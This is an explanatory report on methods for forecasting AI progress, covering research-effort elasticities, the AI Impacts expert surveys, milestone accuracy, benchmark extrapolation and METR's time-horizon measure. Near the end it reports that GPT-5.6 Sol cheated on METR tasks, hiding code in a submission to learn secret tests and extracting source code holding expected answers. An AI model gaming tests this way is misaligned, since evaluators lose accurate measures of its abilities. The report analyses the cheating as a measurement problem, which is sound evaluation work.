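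Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make a similar comparison for AI, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff at the leading labs have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they estimate that effort has also tripled each year. The ratio is therefore about 1, which implies that if effort grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 1.5-fold a year too. The same calculation for chip density, counting only researchers as effort, gives about 5, so a ratio from one field can't be applied to another. The AI figure is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year, which would double the ratio.

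### Researchers against computing power

Staff and chips have grown together, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them produced the progress. This matters if one starts to grow without the other. AI researchers need compute to run experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

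Economists describe the trade-off between researchers and compute with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, people can largely make up for a shortage of compute, for instance by designing better experiments. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. The table shows research output when the number of researchers rises and compute stays fixed, assuming for illustration that the two inputs start with equal weight.

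| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The highest and lowest values in the table correspond to the two estimates in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they measured how much the labs increased their compute per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. The increase was large, which gave a σ of 2.58, implying that compute and researchers are good substitutes.

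Their other model counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, a test at close to full scale takes more compute, so a lab with ten times the compute may still be unable to run more of them. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than salaries, and σ was estimated at −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

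Neither figure is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations, and their staff counts include sales and operations employees as well as researchers. They had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that assuming a fixed ratio could badly distort the second model, because it in effect holds the number of large experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that labs ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

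Tests of AI systems as researchers offer a little more evidence. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how much progress an AI system makes with a given amount of experimental compute. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 made more progress when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that reasoning can replace some experiments. In the most demanding set-up, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as at its ordinary maximum setting, and the total cost was 53% higher. But the 95% interval for the efficiency ratio ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

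### When AI does part of the work

Headcount was a fair proxy for the thinking behind AI research as long as people did all of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, because its AI model Claude writes much of the code. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

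Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate, and a year later 8% did. These estimates too are an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have written less code or different code.

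Research output rises less than proportionally with code output. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that the gain depends on how important code is compared with thinking, writing and running experiments, and on how easily these can replace one another. Suppose code is half of the work and its output rises eightfold. Research output then rises 2.8-fold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, but only 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5.

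A researcher's output also depends on which AI model they use. METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. On this one task, switching to the newer model would make a team about 1.8 times as fast with no new hires.

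Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has become difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more developers refused to join the study because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who would gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured gain is too low. METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 instead compared the lab's progress with its own past. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times.

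A forecaster could try to correct the headcount by adding AI workers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a researcher's working day corresponds to about 500,000 tokens. This implies a workforce of 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. In Davidson's version with researcher-years, a thousandfold rise in the total would count as about 164 ordinary years of trials and would alone give a 26% chance of AGI. But the estimate of 20 million assumes AI systems that work at expert level. By the time such systems exist, AI will already be able to do much of what Davidson's definition of AGI requires, so the count will come too late to help forecast AGI.

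## Lists of expected achievements and the surveys of AI researchers

Davidson counted research effort. Other forecasters instead ask researchers when they expect each achievement on a list. People made such lists for other technologies long before anyone surveyed AI researchers, and many of the predicted dates have passed.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts rated each item on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" down to "What?", and Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. About 45% of the items passed.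 The experts gave high marks to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and the lowest marks to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser doubts they meant only that each item was more likely than not, because they gave a further 25 "less likely" possibilities odds equivalent to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. Every item on the main list should therefore have been above 83%. Someone who gave all 100 items a 90% chance and saw 45 come true would have a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

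Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, so forecasts in the other fields were, together, less accurate than average. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, offers a plausible reason. Someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than happened, and the projection would have been too low only in electronics.

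Albright's method could not have detected a projection that was too low. An innovation that arrived in 1975 scored the same as one that arrived in 1999, and the judges did not consider anything that Kahn and Wiener had left off the list. The 80% for computing is therefore compatible with a large underestimate of what computers would do. Muehlhauser points out that the 45% is also hard to interpret because nobody polled other experts on the same items in 1967. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, were vague, and the judges differed greatly on how many of the 100 had come true.

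An older set of predictions did about as badly. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from that period with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise improved accuracy only slightly, if at all, and specialists in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is discouraging for forecasts of transformative AI because it is defined by its effects.

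Japan's government has run a more systematic version about every five years since 1971. It uses the Delphi method, in which specialists estimate when each development on a long list will occur, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Officials have later checked the old lists and counted full and partial achievements separately, whereas Albright's judges had to fit both into one rating.

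### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest-running exercise of this kind in AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. One earlier poll, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used an easier definition of high-level machine intelligence. Its median respondent gave an even chance of reaching that level around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

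For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in the past year at six leading AI venues. Each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. Grace and colleagues also asked for dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

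| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey drew on six venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues held similar opinions to the others, so the change of sample does not explain the jump. AI Impacts published the fourth survey, with 1,580 respondents, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI in its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

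### From three answers to one date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts surveys gives three pairs of numbers, each matching a probability with a number of years. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give a probability for each of three fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Respondents never see the probability curves that AI Impacts publishes.

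Grace and colleagues then fit a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a standard probability distribution in which the chance of the event arriving t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it. Suppose that someone expects a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers in the 2023 survey. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 reaches those probabilities after 4.9, 20 and 53 years, so it fits well.

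A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can't always match all three points from a respondent's forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point hardly changed the combined forecast.

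The method of combining the curves matters much more. For each future year, Grace and colleagues average all respondents' probabilities, and the headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. Averaging the dates instead would not have worked, because a few people gave extremely distant ones. Among those who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years away.

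Adamczewski took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and pooled the answers about tasks with those about occupations. That gave a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in the pooling. The same answers can therefore give a headline date of 2047 or 2073, depending on how an analyst combines them.

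He is more confident that anyone reporting the survey should show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Respondents seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked a subset of them how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot".

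### Why tasks and occupations are 69 years apart

In all three rounds, respondents put full automation of labour more than sixty years after HLMI, though the two should come at about the same time. AI Impacts assigned people to the two questions at random, so the gap can't be explained by pessimists happening to get the question about occupations.

Grace and colleagues list several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Others may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about feasibility. The order of the questions could also matter. Before estimating the date of full automation, respondents had to estimate dates for four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and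 AI researcher) and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases first probably pushes the final answer later. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last were most often in computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56.

Disagreement among respondents makes the 2116 date even harder to interpret. Adamczewski found that opinion about full automation by 2080 or 2100 splits into two camps, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%. The average passes 50% when the camps are about equal in size, so it could do so in 2116 even if few respondents thought that date likely.

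Most respondents seem to have no settled forecast and to put one together from whatever the question brings to mind. The 69-year gap is larger than any change between survey rounds. Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for tasks, has received far more coverage than the later one, though Grace and colleagues give them equal prominence. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz headed his account of the 2023 results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". That is fair, though the contradictions are visible only because AI Impacts asked the same thing in several ways. A survey with one question would have produced one date and looked much more reliable.

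### Milestones that have come due

The dates for single tasks are easier to check than the date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. The table gives a sample, with 2016 dates from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and outcomes as of December 2026.

| Milestone | Survey | Date of 50% chance | Outcome | Error |
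|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school essay that would get good grades | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | By 2026 | Right or slightly too late |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | By 2026 | At least 19 years too late |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late |
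| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2024 | About 2054 | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than people | 2016 | 2027 | Not yet | Open |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet | Open |

A task can become feasible up to a year before a lab does it, so the true errors on the finished items may be slightly larger.

The mathematics forecasts were by far the least accurate. The question asked when AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each since 2000. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected this in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. By October AI had solved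 hundreds of other important open problems. The median forecast was about 28 years too late, although the researchers made it only 21 months before the event.

Most other forecasters did not expect it either. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off" and that has a Brier score of 0.86. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthroughs, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One correct forecast among many is weak evidence of a better method, because it may have been luck.

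Todd says he was wrong because AI mastered FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, faster than he expected, and because he had expected a wider gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. The AI researchers may have reasoned the same way, which was not foolish in 2024.

The predicted order of the milestones was wrong, as were the dates. In 2023, respondents expected AI to achieve all but six of the 39 tasks within ten years. Of those six, they expected the two mathematical tasks to take longest, at 22 and 27 years, compared with 19 for writing a high-quality machine-learning paper and 17 for wiring a house. AI has now done both mathematical tasks but still can't wire a house. Respondents also expected HLMI three years before the solution of a famous open problem, so anyone relying on their predicted order would have taken the Navier–Stokes proof as a sign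 that AI had already matched people at everything.

Compared with respondents to the 2016 survey, those in 2023 expected AI to replace truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons later, and AI researchers sooner.

### Can a milestone move backwards?

Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in 2023. On its face, this suggests that researchers had concluded AI was progressing more slowly than they once thought, even though the field went from AlphaGo to GPT-4 in those years.

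The survey method is part of the explanation. Grace and colleagues kept every task on the list, even those AI might already have done, so that they could compare rounds. But a gamma curve starts on the day of the survey, so it can't put a milestone in the past. If respondents in 2016 correctly expected a task to become feasible in 2021, the next survey would still have to date it to 2022 or later, and the comparison would show a delay. Respondents who had not noticed the achievement would push the date later still.

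The bias was much smaller between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because they were only a little over a year apart. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. Because more than a year had also passed, the average remaining wait fell by over two years. Some dates moved far more between 2016 and 2023. AI Impacts reported that the 2016 respondents expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2049, while the 2023 respondents expected it by about 2030.

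### Asking how far the field has come

In 2012, as Erdil describes, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the progress needed for human-level ability their field had made in the past twenty years, rather than asking them for a date. He extended their answers at the same pace and got a forecast of a century or longer. The method is attractive because experts only have to recall a period they have lived through.

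If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps going at the same speed, the remaining time is

T × (1 − f)/f

If an expert thinks the field covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, the rest would take another 180 years at the same pace. Any estimate below one sixth implies that more than a century remains.

This estimate assumes a steady pace. If total progress doubles every five years instead, a field that is 10% of the way there needs only 3.3 more doublings, or about 17 years. Todd made a similar mistake with benchmarks, and says he was slow to see that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The twenty years that Hanson's experts were asked about also ended just as neural networks were starting to work well, so even an accurate memory of that period would have been a poor guide to the next ten years.

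Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts got a very different answer with their own version of the question. They asked researchers how much of the progress to human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it. The median projection was 19 years. The formula gives that figure for someone who has worked in an area for five years, the median in the survey, and thinks 21% of the gap closed in that time. For the 2023 respondents, human-level AI was therefore 19 years away by this method, 24 years away by the direct question about tasks, and 93 years away by the one about occupations.

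The 19-year estimate also assumes a constant pace, but 60% of the respondents who were asked said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Correcting for this would bring the date closer. A harder problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring the distance to human-level performance. A researcher who says that speech recognition is 80% of the way there may be thinking of error rates, hours of work left or something vaguer.

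### What a survey of opinion is good for

Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Much of the criticism concerns who answers. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, compared with 4% for another recent survey of similar size and design, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to opt in because of strong views about AI risk. AI Impacts also looked up people who had not replied. Those who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and they expect HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

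This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the forecasts failed because AI researchers in general held the mistaken view. A perfectly representative sample of them in December 2024 would still have put the mathematics milestone decades too late.

Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and wants people to treat them as rough estimates. She argues that there is no alternative to guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up or regulate a technology is already acting on a guess about the future, and she thinks the stated guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She adds that trustworthy quantitative models would be better still where they exist. Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s, well before the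 survey's date of 2047.

A second defence is that changes in the forecasts may be informative even if the dates themselves are unreliable. AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, so the effects of wording should roughly cancel out when rounds are compared. The thirteen-year drop in 2023 supports this, since AI has continued to beat expectations since then. Other revisions fit this defence less well. The date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier. The date for solving a famous mathematics problem appears to have moved from 2050 to about 2054 between the last two rounds, shortly before AI did it, although differences in how analysts combined the answers may explain part of that shift.

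Respondents who use their evidence fully should be as likely to move their forecasts later as earlier in the next survey, because they would already have allowed for any change they could foresee. If each survey reliably gave earlier dates than the last, a reader could improve on the latest one by moving its dates earlier. Four surveys are too few to show whether researchers' forecasts consistently lag behind the evidence, but their mathematics answers suggest that they gave the previous two years of progress too little weight.

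Surveys can also collect opinions about inputs. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least. Cotra underrated algorithmic progress too. But suspiciously many answers were 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues think that some people misunderstood the question.

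Survey results are also slow to appear. AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in the same month as the Navier–Stokes solution.

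## Benchmark scores plotted against compute and against time

Survey respondents had to judge the pace of AI progress from memory. A forecaster can instead fit a curve to benchmark scores and extend it, so the forecast depends much less on how a question is worded. Plotting scores against training compute shows what score to expect from a given amount of compute, but getting a date also requires a projection of compute. A plot against release dates gives a date directly, provided that whatever drove the past trend continues.

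### Scores against training compute

Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, posted in December 2020, used GPT-3's benchmark scores to estimate how much compute near-perfect performance would require. OpenAI had trained the model in eight sizes and tested each on dozens of benchmarks, from trivia to arithmetic. Finnveden put the scores on a common scale, with random guessing at 0 and the best possible result at 1, and plotted them against each model's loss, which scaling laws relate to compute. The largest model's scores roughly matched the trend among the smaller ones. By extending the trends, he estimated that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, or perhaps two after allowing for better software.

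He checked the trend in 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM's scores were close to the lines, if anything a little above them. GPT-4, released in 2023 and trained with roughly 70 times GPT-3's compute, scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. GPT-3 had scored 79%, and people score about 96%. Two orders of magnitude was the better estimate, at least for that benchmark.

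David Owen of Epoch AI ran a more systematic backtest in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He gathered results from eleven model families whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. He fitted curves to the smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with about ten times as much compute. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual tasks from the larger BIG-Bench collection, they were off by 18 points, which was still much better than chance.

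Averaging helps because higher-than-expected scores on some tasks offset lower-than-expected scores on others. If the misses had been independent, averaging 23 tasks would have cut an 18-point error to about 4 points. The actual error was 6 points, which suggests that the misses were partly correlated. Most capability milestones resemble single tasks, so an accurate forecast of the average is little help in predicting when AI will be able to wire a house or prove a theorem.

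The test was also fairly short-range. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Scores on single tasks are hard to predict partly because some stay near zero for a long time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did far better. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 could barely do short sums, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters, the second-largest size. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if extrapolating from the scores of smaller models would not have predicted it. If many important abilities are emergent, extrapolation will fail for the abilities that forecasters most need to predict.

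Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps come from the scoring. More than 92% of the cases they found in BIG-Bench used one of two all-or-nothing measures. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is correct is

p⁵

Suppose a model must get five independent steps right to answer a question, and gets each step right with probability p. As p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump in the benchmark score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores rose smoothly with model size.

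Smooth measures often exist, but a forecaster has to find the right one before the jump and know how many steps the task contains. This is easy for five-digit sums and much harder for writing a publishable paper. The people who pay for AI also care about complete answers, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew gradually.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes one result that followed the trend from smaller models and one that did not. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. On a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

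### The reasoning models of 2024

Finnveden and Owen both treated training compute as the quantity that determines a score. That stopped being a good approximation in September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to train o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. On a 2024 math competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. When OpenAI let o1 try each problem 1,000 times and picked the best-looking answer, it solved 93%. Until then, jumps that large had usually required a new generation of models.

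OpenAI showed that accuracy still rose steadily with the logarithm of both the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer. But the same trained model could now get different scores depending on how much compute it used to answer, and a chart with a single axis for training compute could not show this. Owen's method therefore had the same limitation as Cotra's brain-based model, which also tracked only training compute.

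Epoch AI later found that several measures of capability clearly began to improve faster around the release of the reasoning models. It cautions that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage score stops being informative when models approach 100%, so most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. METR's time horizon avoids this because it measures tasks by how long they take a person, which has no fixed maximum. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the time horizon is calculated.

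METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that software can score. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times.

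Next, an AI system attempts every task six times. METR's staff and software check the runs for cheating, then fit a curve to the successes and failures. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, and a convenient way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The system then has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

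METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that chart means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A time horizon is measured in human working time, though many people read it as how long the AI works. When an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than a person. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a recent hire, because METR's testers start without background knowledge.

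A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of about that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one such task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from random slips, which become more likely the longer a task goes on, far fewer tasks would show all successes or all failures. Much of what METR measures is therefore which tasks a model can do at all, and task length predicts that only roughly.

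### From seven months to 3.6

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months (roughly 210 days) since 2019. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, with horizons reaching eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours.

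METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks, and changed the software used to run them. The table lists its estimates alongside earlier and later ones, and the last column converts each doubling time to annual growth.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run figure used in August 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2019–2025, old tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
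| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's report of November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10-fold |

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of row. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, takes five more doublings. That would happen in late 2028 if each doubling takes 210 days, or in early 2027 if each takes 89.

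Some of the change comes from the tasks rather than the models. When METR revised its tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Nearly all of these changes were within the margins of error. But lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth without any new model. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but concludes that it should define more carefully which tasks it wants to represent.

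The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

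This affects the apparent acceleration, because the best models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes, 2023) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (about an hour, February 2025). A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore includes some of that easier growth. But growth stayed fast afterwards. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. That is close to METR's latest figure and much slower than a doubling every 89 days. This estimate rests on only two models, but neither was in the flat stretch.

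Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times instead of exact ones, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and taking those attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged because it shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time would change if METR's testers on the hardest tasks were systematically better than the rest, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

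METR also found that an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, fits badly because the trend shows no sign of slowing. The poor fit is not evidence that the trend has no ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential.

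### Where the measurement gives out

The revised set has only 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. Timing one person on a week-long task costs a week of a skilled professional's pay, and a meaningful average requires several people.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress at the current rate. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR after writing the Biological Anchors report, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the benchmark had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The position of the fitted curve depends on the tasks a model sometimes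 fails, so when few are left, much longer horizons can also fit the data. By May 2026, METR had added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR counted cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. For example, the model hid code in an intermediate submission to learn about the secret tests, and in another task it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

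| How METR treats cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is 24 times the lowest, a gap of about 17 months of growth at a doubling every 3.6 months. Each rule is defensible. A model that cheated might have been unable to solve the task honestly, or it might have taken a shortcut on a task it could have solved. But leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR relied on other benchmarks and the long-run trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, so it was using the trend to interpret a measurement that was supposed to test the trend.

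METR replaced the task set again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended it to much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Most human times in the new set are estimates, so the top of the scale depends on experts' guesses.

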